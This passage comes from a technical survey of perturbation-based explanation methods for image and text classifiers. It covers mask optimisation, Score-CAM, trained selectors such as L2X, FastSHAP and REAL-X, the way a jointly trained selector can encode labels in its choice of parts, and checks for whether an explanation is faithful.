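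*TracLLM* clearly beat the random-mask methods with similar compute, but giving the model one passage at a time worked almost as well in about a hundredth of the time. This simple test suits these attacks because each planted passage can usually cause the wrong answer alone. Removing one passage at a time fails for the same reason, since the remaining planted passages still cause the wrong answer. Testing passages alone would fail when an answer combines facts from two passages, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". It therefore makes sense to test passages alone first, then run a search if no single passage reproduces the answer.

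Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, looks for a small part of an input that still produces a given result. It tests large pieces first, then smaller ones, and discards any that can be removed without losing the result. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions an AI agent relies on to decide when to use a skill, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples in a prompt.

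Suppose the goal is to keep the score of "not a bad film" above 0.5. Neither half, "not a" or "bad film", is enough. The algorithm then tries leaving out single words. It can drop "a" and "film", but dropping "not" or "bad" lowers the score to 0.5 or below, so it returns "not bad".

*SkillReducer* assumes that adding text to a successful selection never makes it fail. This isn't always true, since adding one word can reverse a meaning. Without that assumption, the algorithm guarantees only that removing any single remaining piece would make the selection fail, and a smaller successful selection may exist. It also returns just one selection, even if others would work equally well.

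## Learning which parts to perturb

The searches described so far try masks one after another. Papers also describe masks as "learned", which can refer to three different procedures. Mask optimisation adjusts a mask for one input by gradient descent. Score-CAM and ViT-CX build their masks from features the model has already learned. A selector is a separate network, trained on many inputs, that can explain a new one in a single pass.

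### Optimising a mask for one image

Gradient descent needs masks that can change gradually. If each pixel can take any value from 0 (fully replaced) to 1 (fully kept), one backward pass through the network shows how the output would respond to a small change at every pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use these gradients to look for the smallest area whose removal stops the model recognising an object. In its simplest form, the method minimises

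λ × Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(x, m),

where m(u) is the mask's value at pixel u and f(x, m) is the probability of the class after masking image x. The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes, and the second how much of the prediction survives. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them.

For the bicycle, with area measured as the number of regions removed, removing the frame adds a penalty of λ and leaves a score of 0.2. Removing the frame and both wheels adds a penalty of 3λ and leaves a score of 0.1. The method therefore removes only the frame if λ is between 0.05 and 0.7, and the whole bicycle if λ is below 0.05.

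On its own, this objective often produces adversarial artefacts, which are patterns that lower the network's output without removing the evidence. A full-resolution mask for a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, and gradient descent can adjust each one to lower that output. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask left a pole intact and added sharp artefacts to the sky. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. The network no longer recognised either object, but the masks didn't show where the evidence was.

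Fong and Vedaldi therefore minimise a longer objective:

λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average over τ of f(x shifted by τ, m).

- The first term still penalises the removed area.
- The second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, written ∇m(u). With β = 3, as in the paper, a jump from 0 to 1 in one step costs 1, while four steps of 0.25 cost only 0.06 in total. Scattered, noisy masks therefore become expensive.
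- The third averages the output over random shifts of a few pixels. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the image no longer helps.

The method adjusts a mask of only 28 by 28 values, which it enlarges eightfold and blurs, so the mask cannot form fine patterns. It replaces masked regions with a strongly blurred version of the image, because constant colours and noise create sharp edges more easily. One explanation takes 300 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass.

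To check that the masks had found real evidence, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them and used them to perturb 5,000 images with blur, constant colours and noise. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the optimisation had used only blur. The masks also revealed that, for the class "chocolate sauce", blurring a spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar of sauce, probably because spoons are more common than jars in the training images for that class.

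Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks had mixed results against a sliding patch. When they drew boxes around the highlighted areas, the boxes missed the object in 43.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 48.6% for the patch. But in the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls on the right object, their method scored 37.5% on COCO images and the patch scored 44.5%. They noticed that their method struggled with very small objects, because the penalties favour large, smooth masks. Both tests measure how well the heatmaps match labelled objects, not how faithfully they explain the model's predictions.

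### Fixing the area

Output, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no principled way to choose λ₁ and λ₂. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove the trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For each area a, they look for the smooth mask that keeps exactly that share of the image and gives the highest output. They then report the smallest area whose mask reaches a target output, such as the score of the intact image, and call that mask an extremal perturbation.

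Suppose each of the bicycle's four regions covers a quarter of the image. With 25% of the image, the best mask keeps the frame and scores 0.3. With 50%, it keeps the frame and one wheel and scores 0.9, the same as the full image. The extremal perturbation therefore keeps 50% of the image, and finding it doesn't require choosing how heavily to penalize area.

The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and comparing them with the sorted values of a perfect mask. For a mask with four pixels and an area of 50%, the perfect list is 0, 0, 1, 1. If the current values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.22. It falls to zero only when two pixels are fully kept and two fully replaced. The penalty still has a weight, but the weight is set so large that its exact value hardly matters.

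Fong and colleagues smooth the mask by giving each pixel roughly the largest nearby value, after reducing each value according to its distance from that pixel. The mask's edges fade gradually, but a fully kept pixel stays fully kept. Ordinary smoothing would leave small kept areas only partly kept, because it averages them with their surroundings.

Each area takes 1,600 iterations, so the six areas in the paper's standard setup take 9,600. RISE uses 4,000 to 8,000 masks per image and needs no backward passes. The table compares the methods' percentage accuracy in the pointing game.

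| Images and network | RISE | Grad-CAM | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 51.5 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 56.5 |

Optimised masks beat random ones by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Grad-CAM, which needs much less compute, did better than both in three of the four rows.

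In principle, an extremal perturbation also shows that no smaller mask would reach the target, but gradient descent can miss a better mask, and the method tests only a few mask areas. The optimiser can also find masks that make the network respond more strongly than it does to the full image. Keeping about 15% of one photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

Gradient-guided methods also did worse than random search on BoolQ and worse than TRACE on hallucinated answers.

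### Masks from the model's own features

A convolutional network computes many activation maps, each showing where in the image one learned feature responds. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses these maps as masks.

1. Run the network on the intact image and save the activation maps from a late layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
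3. Multiply the image by each map and run the network on the result.
4. Weight each map by the class score it produced, and add the weighted maps to form the heatmap.

Grad-CAM also combines activation maps but takes their weights from gradients, while Score-CAM needs only forward passes. Score-CAM calls the model about once per map, so explaining a prediction from the last convolutional layer takes about 512 calls for VGG-16 and about 2,048 for ResNet-50.

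The masks follow boundaries that matter to the network, unlike regions from the Segment Anything Model. But Score-CAM can test only the combinations of parts that its maps contain. Suppose one map covers the bicycle's wheels, another the frame and a third the wall. Keeping each area alone gives scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, but Score-CAM does not test a wheel and the frame together, which would give 0.9. This problem is less severe with real maps because they are broader and overlap.

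ViT-CX (Xie et al., 2023) adapts the approach to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and compute a list of numbers (an embedding) for each patch. The numbers at the same position in every patch's list form a map of the image, much like an activation map. ViT-CX groups similar maps to reduce the number of masks, then runs the model on the masked images and weights the masks by their effect on the output.

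Neither method needs gradients, but both have to read the model's internal activations, so they work on a network the user can download but not on a commercial service that returns only an answer. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) adapts activation maps to each input. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) instead works on relevance propagation, which needs no masks.

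### Training a network to draw masks

Optimising a separate mask for every image repeats much of the same work. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, train a selector to produce the mask directly. The selector receives an image and a class, and its training minimises

λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f(M) + λ₃ f(1 − M)^λ₄.

TV(M) measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, and AV(M) is the average mask value. f(M) is the classifier's probability for the class when only the area selected by the mask remains, and f(1 − M) is the probability when that area is removed. The selector therefore learns to draw small, smooth masks over areas that are enough for the prediction and whose removal prevents it.

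Dabkowski and Gal prevent two shortcuts when training the selector. If the selector always received the correct class, it would learn to ignore the class and outline the most prominent object, so in 30% of cases they supply a wrong class and penalise any mask it produces. They also vary the replacement value at random, using a blurred image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so the selector can't exploit one particular replacement.

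A selector is also less likely to create adversarial artefacts, because the same network must produce masks for all images. An artefact that works across many images is harder to learn than one fitted to a single image.

Dabkowski and Gal trained on 250,000 ImageNet images. One pass through them takes about 350,000 runs of the classifier, because the 70% of images paired with a correct class need two runs each. Fong and Vedaldi's method could optimise masks for nearly 1,200 images with that many runs. Once trained, the selector produces more than 100 masks a second without the classifier. But training requires the classifier's gradients, so a user who can see only its outputs can't use the method.

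With a GoogLeNet classifier, boxes drawn from the masks missed the object in 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks. A box placed in the centre of every image missed it in 46.3%. Part of the selector is a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so some of the improvement may come from the selector outlining objects independently of the classifier, as the Segment Anything Model does, rather than from better explanations. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the selector may have its own biases. They also trained one from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found its masks easy to interpret, but they didn't measure whether those masks were faithful.

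### Selecting the most informative parts

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced, looks for the k parts that reveal most about the model's output. It measures this with mutual information:

I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(Y | X_S) − log P(Y) ].

Here X_S is the content of the selected parts, Y is the model's predicted class and E is an average over inputs. With two equally common classes, the value is 0.69 if the selected parts always determine the class and 0 if they give no information about it. The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so L2X only has to maximise the first.

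However, the model makes predictions from whole inputs, so it doesn't directly provide P(Y | X_S). L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, to estimate the model's prediction from the selected parts alone. The predictor's average log-probability cannot exceed that of the true P(Y | X_S), so increasing it raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

1. The selector reads the whole input and gives every part a weight.
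2. The method draws k parts at random according to these weights. During training, it softens the choice so that each part has a value between 0 and 1, which lets gradients reach the selector.
3. The predictor sees the selected parts, with zeros elsewhere, and predicts the model's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make that prediction more accurate.

For each new input, the selector runs once and returns the k parts with the largest weights. Training uses the original model's outputs but not its gradients, so L2X works on more models than Dabkowski and Gal's method.

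On IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, the original classifier's prediction stayed the same for over 90% of reviews when it was given only the ten words L2X had selected. On images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, keeping four of 49 patches preserved 95.8% of predictions. Guessing between the two classes in each test would match about half the predictions. Chen and colleagues give no results for random parts or LIME on the same reviews and digits, so these figures don't show how much L2X's training improved the selection.

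### Learning to predict Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output a Shapley value for every part. The obvious approach would be to compute many Shapley values and train the network to imitate them, but that would take far too long for images. FastSHAP instead uses the weighted fit from KernelSHAP as its training objective. At each step it draws an image, a class and a random mask, and reduces

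[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²,

where v(∅) is the output with everything removed, and the sum covers the predicted attributions φᵢ of the parts in S.

Suppose the network predicts attributions of 0.1 for each of the bicycle's wheels and 0.5 for the frame, and the mask keeps one wheel and the frame. The model's actual output rises by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, but the attributions for the kept parts add up to 0.6, so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. If masks are drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights, a flexible enough network with enough data would learn the Shapley values exactly, provided its attributions add up to the total change in output.

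FastSHAP computes v(S) with a copy of the classifier trained to reproduce the original's outputs from masked images, so its attributions partly describe the copy.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They divided each image into 196 regions. Their inclusion and exclusion scores resemble insertion and deletion, but they measure how often the predicted class stays the same, and they use another network trained on masked images. These are the results for Imagenette.

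| Method | Inclusion (higher is better) | Exclusion (lower is better) | Minutes to explain 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1,089.5 |
| KernelSHAP on a masked-image copy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 586.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion score, while KernelSHAP using a copy of the model trained on masked images had the best inclusion score. The same two methods scored best on CIFAR-10. KernelSHAP produced noisy heatmaps with its default number of masks, so more masks might have improved it. FastSHAP can reduce such noise by learning from similar images, but it may therefore explain unusual images poorly.

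On three tabular datasets, where the researchers could obtain accurate Shapley values, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP, while the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. A user who can run more evaluations than that for each input can therefore get a more accurate answer from sampling than from FastSHAP.

### When the training pays off

FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette and 694 minutes on CIFAR-10. How many explanations it must produce to recover that time depends on the method it is compared with.

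| Alternative | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | about 135 images | about 1,530 images |
| Grad-CAM | about 560,000 images | about 2 million images |

Sampling masks is therefore the better choice for explaining a few dozen predictions. A selector suits a service that explains thousands of predictions from one model, especially if users expect immediate answers. If the model is updated, the selector may have to be retrained. But FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods on both scores when trained on only a quarter of the Imagenette images.

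For vision transformers, *Learning to Explain* (2023), which shares its title with the L2X paper, describes a selector called LTX. LTX scores each of an image's 196 patches by applying the same small network to the patch's representation, then enlarges the scores into a heatmap. *Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers* (2022) builds selection into the classifier by adding an extra token that learns to choose patches. Its training objective combines the classification and selection errors. This avoids a separate selector but produces a new classifier, so it doesn't explain one already in use.

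These methods are also harder to apply to language models. FastSHAP outputs one set of attributions for each class, but a chatbot can give too many different answers to treat each one as a class. A selector would have to take the answer as input along with the prompt, and its training examples would have to cover the kinds of answers users ask about.

### How a selector can cheat

A selector that trains together with its predictor can learn to encode the answer in its choice of which parts to keep. Suppose a classifier sorts images into bicycles and scooters, which are equally common. Each image has four patches, and the selector may keep one. The top-left and bottom-right patches always show the same plain wall. The top-right patch shows the handlebars, which identify the class with 90% certainty.

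The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify it. It could then keep the top-left patch for every bicycle and the bottom-right patch for every scooter, even if those patches show only wall. The predictor would soon learn to infer the label from the patch's position. It would be right every time, although the wall contains no evidence about the class.

The training objective rewards this. The table gives the predictor's average log-probability for the correct class, where 0 is the best possible value.

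| Selected patch | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Handlebars in every image | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Wall, in a position that reveals the class | 0 | −0.69 |

When the networks are trained together, encoding the class in the patch's position scores higher than showing the handlebars. A predictor trained only on random masks doesn't learn to link the patch's position to the class. If it sees only a piece of wall, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, so the log-probability is log 0.5 = −0.69 and showing the handlebars scores higher.

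Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this is a general problem. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many parts as classes, the best solution to the joint objective with a penalty on size selects at most one part. Selecting one region from a grid of 49 gives 49 possible codes, while selecting four gives 211,876, enough to convey how uncertain the selector is as well as the class.

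Their experiment with L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an extreme example. The selector kept only one pixel of each image, which isn't enough information to identify the digit reliably, yet the predictor was correct 96.0% of the time. When a predictor trained on random masks was given the same pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as always predicting "1".

A selector can also leave out a part of the input that determines which other parts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal blood level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, might make heart imaging the best evidence, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose whether to keep only the heart image or only the X-ray. The predictor can then infer the troponin level from that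 choice, so the explanation doesn't need to include it.

### Training the predictor separately

Their remedy, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning a code.

1. Keep each part of every training input with probability 0.5, whatever the input contains.
2. Train the predictor to predict the label from these random selections.
3. Train the selector to choose parts that help this predictor, with a penalty for each part it keeps.

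The two networks can train at the same time, as long as the predictor is never trained on the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues check finished explanations with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained in the same way. Some evaluations instead retrain a predictor on the selector's masks, which would let it learn the selector's code again.

They also tested INVASE, another method that trains both networks together, and BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training. For each method, the table shows the percentage of MNIST digits that its own predictor identified from the selected pixels, and the percentage that EVAL-X identified from the same pixels.

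| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The comparison with BASE-X suggests that separate training made most of the difference, since the two methods otherwise work similarly. L2X was at a disadvantage because Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest selection that kept L2X's own accuracy within five points of the accuracy of a predictor that saw the whole image. That rule favours the most efficient code, and a larger selection might have contained more of the digit.

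In three artificial datasets where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

Two radiologists ranked the four methods on chest X-rays by whether their selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 over 50 images, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. This result suggests that REAL-X's selections are useful to doctors, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to a particular classifier.

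Another limit of REAL-X is that its predictor is trained on selections that keep about half the parts, but the selector usually keeps far fewer. A random mask on a 784-pixel digit keeps about 392 pixels, and almost never fewer than 340. The network therefore has to extrapolate when it predicts from a handful of pixels, which also makes EVAL-X's exact scores for very small selections uncertain. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may be hard to train perfectly, although they found that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of separate networks trained for each selection.

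The EVAL-X comparison also favours REAL-X, because both use a predictor trained on the same kind of random masks. In these experiments the predictors learned from the true labels, so the selections show which parts of the data predict the label. To explain an existing classifier, the predictor would have to learn from that classifier's outputs, and it could still respond to masked inputs differently from the classifier.

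Separate training doesn't stop a selector from choosing one-sided evidence either. If a review calls a film "superb" in one sentence and "dull" in another, the selector can use the whole review to infer that the verdict is positive, then keep only "superb". The predictor gets the verdict right without any code because "superb" does support it. But the explanation leaves out "dull" and whatever made the classifier discount it.

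FastSHAP avoids the positional code differently. Its masks are random, and the model that scores them stays fixed while the explainer learns. Predicting a high value for a piece of wall would only increase the error, because keeping or removing the wall doesn't change that model's output.

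## Checking whether the choice of parts was good

A heatmap looks much the same whether or not the method behind it tested the right combinations of parts. To check, the user can vary one decision at a time and see whether the explanation changes. The checks below are ordered roughly from easiest to most laborious.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run random search with the same number of model calls | Random search scores as well or better |
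| Repeat with new random seeds | The top parts change from run to run |
| Change the division | The highlighted area moves, or evidence for the prediction becomes evidence against it |
| Change the replacement value | The same changes appear, although the parts are identical |
| Use a score that the method did not optimise | The lead over simpler methods disappears |
| Explain a model with a planted cue | The cue does not rank near the top |

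### Random search and new seeds

Suppose greedy search picks ten regions from a 49-region grid. It scores 49 + 48 + … + 40 = 445 sets, so random search should also score 445 masks, each keeping ten regions. If the greedy set scores 0.85 and the best random mask scores 0.84, greedy search did barely better than random search. Elaborate methods can fail this check, as gradient search, Taylor search and Anchors did on BoolQ. On a short text, a tie may only mean that both methods found the best mask.

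Comparing an explanation with a fixed mask in the middle of the image takes even less computation. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, kept an explanation's pixels unchanged and looked for the smallest change to the other pixels that altered the prediction. A larger minimum change is better because it means the unchanged pixels do more to secure the prediction. On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, LIME's explanation scored 0.6297 and a central square of the same size scored 0.6154, a difference of about 2%. A single photograph isn't enough to judge LIME in general, but a score of 0.63 means little without a comparison like this.

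Running a randomized method five or ten times with different seeds will show whether the top parts are stable. Different runs can return different sets that are equally good. On the bicycle, one run might return the frame and wheel A, and another the frame and wheel B, with both sets scoring 0.9. The user should then report both. If the scores clearly differ, the budget was probably too small.

Repeating a deterministic method doesn't test it, because the answer is the same every time, but the user can test it by changing how it breaks ties. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for small sets of pixels that kept an image classifier confident. For one network, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images, which they traced to the way their search broke ties.

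### A new division and a new fill

To check the choice of parts, the user can shift a grid by half a cell or double the number of superpixels, then compare the explanations. Attribution values will change even if nothing is wrong, as they did when the bicycle's wheels became one region, so it is better to compare how the areas rank. If the frame still comes first, the wheels second and the wall last, the explanation passes. This check deserves more effort than trying another attribution formula, because Pihlgren and Främling found that switching from a grid to superpixels usually affected the score more than changing the formula did.

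For the replacement value, comparing two different kinds of fill, such as a constant colour and content that fits the surroundings, is more informative than comparing two shades of grey.

The division and the fill also affect each other. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested a popular fill that gives each superpixel its own average colour. It found that this hid less information from the classifier than using one colour for every superpixel, and that the problem grew with the number of superpixels. A small superpixel is already nearly uniform, so its average colour barely changes it. Moving from 50 superpixels to 500 with this fill therefore also weakens every removal, so it is best to run all four combinations of two divisions and two fills.

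### Judging a search by its own goal

Greedy search picks regions using the same model outputs that the insertion curve plots, so a high insertion score mainly shows that the search worked. The same is true of any method judged by the score it maximises.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network, Ra-NEM, to output rankings that directly optimise insertion and deletion. Its score on insertion minus deletion averaged 0.494 across four image networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE, but on VGG-16 Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking for each new image without testing any masks on it.

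The other measures used to evaluate Ra-NEM differ in how independent they are of its training goal. One is the smallest share of an image whose removal changes the predicted class. For ResNet-50, this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. But this measure is close to the training goal, because it also removes the top-ranked pixels first and replaces them with zeros, one of the three fills used in Ra-NEM's training.

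Sensitivity to noise is a more independent check. Ra-NEM's explanations changed less than those of the eight other methods when the researchers added small disturbances to the input. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation faithful, though, since a heatmap that always highlights the centre would be perfectly stable.

Another test replaces the network's weights with random ones. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Ra-NEM's explanations before and after had a correlation of 0.051, which is a good result. However, Ra-NEM takes the network's internal activations as input instead of the image, so randomizing the weights also scrambles its input, and a low correlation was to be expected.

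μ-fidelity is a useful independent score for a search that optimises insertion. Plain gradients score higher on it than greedy search for one CLIP network. The measure in *c-Eval* is another option if the user has access to gradients.

### Planting a cue

A planted cue gives the tester a known right answer.

1. Add a cue, such as a small coloured square, to the training images of one class, and train a copy of the model.
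2. Remove the cue from some test images and add it to others, to confirm that the predictions follow it.
3. Explain the copy's predictions with the same division, masks and replacement value as before.
4. Count how often the part containing the cue ranks first.

The second step is necessary because a model may not learn the cue. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) trained models to recognise the shape of an object in scenes where the wall colour usually matched the correct label. Models that relied on the wall colour lost accuracy when the match was reversed at test time, which showed how much each model relied on it. The paper's method scores how strongly the output responds to a change in the wall colour and to a change in the shape. Across 52 training checkpoints, the difference between the two scores correlated at 0.936 with the models' reliance on the wall colour. In other experiments, some models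 didn't learn the behaviour that the training data was meant to produce.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test in which researchers planted a cue in film reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. But the articles received just 8.6% of its total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

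That experiment tested attention, but one-at-a-time removal would probably miss the cue too, because each review contains many interchangeable articles.

The cue should be as hard to find as the evidence the user is worried about. A coloured square that fills exactly one grid cell is an easy test, while a mark that is smaller than a region or appears twice is harder. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides synthetic images of birds whose parts can be removed individually, which allows tests with realistic removals. Passing these tests shows that the method and its settings can find such evidence, but the explanation of the original model could still be wrong.

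Passages that people have marked as important aren't a substitute for a planted cue, because a model can make the same prediction as a person based on different words. One of the traps listed in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) is treating these passages as the correct answer.

### Scores from different divisions

Two explanations can have different scores only because they divide the input into different regions. With four regions, the bicycle's Shapley ranking has an insertion score of 0.62 and a deletion score of 0.30. If the two wheels form one region, the ranking is still frame, wheels, wall, but adding the regions produces outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an insertion score of 0.55. Removing them gives a deletion score of 0.325. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores falls from 0.32 to 0.225, although the model and the order of importance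 are the same.

A fair comparison converts both explanations to pixel scores and removes the same share of the image at each step. When the explanations are sets instead of rankings, the sets should be about the same size. Vu and colleagues point out that a method can raise its score on their measure by including unnecessary pixels, so in most of their experiments every explanation covers 10% of the input.

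The shape of the regions can also affect the test. Blücher and colleagues found that, with simple fills, a classifier stayed more confident when the removed regions were SAM segments than when they were squares. This is probably because the outline of a removed object still shows what it was, as with a grey patch in the shape of a dog. Scores are therefore not directly comparable when one explanation is tested by removing semantic segments and another by removing squares.

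### How the replacement value changes the rankings

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes random rankings in its removal tests because an unfamiliar fill can lower the output by itself. If removing random pixels lowers the output almost as much as removing the top-ranked ones, most of the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the explanation.

*DECAF* gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and compares the model's outputs at each stage. In its experiments, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The part of the response that agreed with a real difference between the complete images barely changed, while responses to differences that had no meaningful effect in the complete images grew more than fourfold.

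Blücher and colleagues examined how this affects published comparisons. They ranked six explanation methods and a random baseline in 40 setups, using 100 ImageNet images. The setups combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels between 25 and 5,000, and two versions of ResNet-50. In each setup, they removed superpixels once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important.

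The table lists three of the methods from best to worst for two of the fills. Saliency and integrated gradients (IG) both use gradients, and LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Fill | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from another training image | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
| Content generated by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

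Integrated gradients ranked first or last depending on the fill and the order of removal. Across all 40 setups, removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. Someone promoting a method could pick a setup in which it ranks first, a risk that *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) discusses.

The cause is how far each test lets an explanation outscore a random ranking. Suppose that with one fill, removing superpixels at random leaves an average output of 0.2. Removing the most important superpixels first can beat this by at most 0.2, because the output can't fall below 0. Removing the least important first can beat it by up to 0.8, because the output can rise to 1. With a gentler fill that leaves an average of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. When the limit is low, the methods' scores are close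 together, so small differences change their order.

The two limits always add up to 1, so Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements over random. The random average cancels out, which leaves the symmetric relevance gain. For the bicycle's Shapley ranking, the gain is 0.32, with 0.175 from deletion and 0.145 from insertion.

With the combined score, the 40 setups produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. For LRP, the variance across setups was 0.0005 with the combined score, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 with the two separate scores. This makes the combined score a better choice for comparing methods. But the setups could still agree on a wrong ranking, and all 40 used removal tests on ordinary photographs.

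A user also can't choose a suitable fill by eye. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed only in their training, yet when constant colours covered much of the image, one version's confidence fell while the other's stayed high. Blücher and colleagues conclude that people's judgment of such images is unreliable because it has no connection to the model.

### When the remaining parts mean nothing to people

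A search for the smallest sufficient set only has to keep the model confident, so it can return a set that is meaningless to the reader. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model answered questions about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

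The method often reduced inputs to one or two words. Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still do the tasks by showing the original inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced ones to another. They used 200 examples per task, all of which the model had answered correctly.

| Task | People's accuracy on original inputs (%) | On reduced inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
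| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs: the second follows from the first | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: the second contradicts the first | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The model gave the same answers in both columns. People's accuracy fell least on the last two kinds of sentence pair, so the remaining words were more informative in some tasks than in others. When workers had to choose between a reduced input and one shortened at random, they picked each about half the time.

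Carter and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. They looked for the smallest sets of pixels that kept the networks' confidence at 99%. On average, these sets covered less than 5% of an image, or fewer than about 50 pixels, and they looked like scattered dots to people. When the researchers kept 5% of each image, the networks' confidence was on average 0.012 to 0.035 higher than on the full images.

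These may be bad explanations. A question containing only the word "did" is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles a real question. The search also selects whatever keeps the confidence high, including quirks of a single network. Carter and colleagues' own results give this view some support. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the reduced images made for it, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same data correctly classified only 25.8% of them, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

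The other reading, which both groups of researchers favour, is that the explanation is faithful and the model is bad. Feng and colleagues give the example of the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a paragraph that describes two teams. Without the word "Broncos", a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays around 0.9. A low attribution for "Broncos" therefore describes the model's behaviour correctly. Feng and colleagues blame training that never teaches a model to lower its confidence when the evidence is missing.

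Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the dataset. They trained new classifiers only on images with 95% of the pixels masked. On test images masked in the same way, these classifiers were almost as accurate as classifiers trained and tested on full images. However, the original network processed the whole image before the search chose the pixels, so the positions of those pixels may encode the network's prediction, as a selector's masks can. The new classifiers could then succeed without much evidence from the pixel values.

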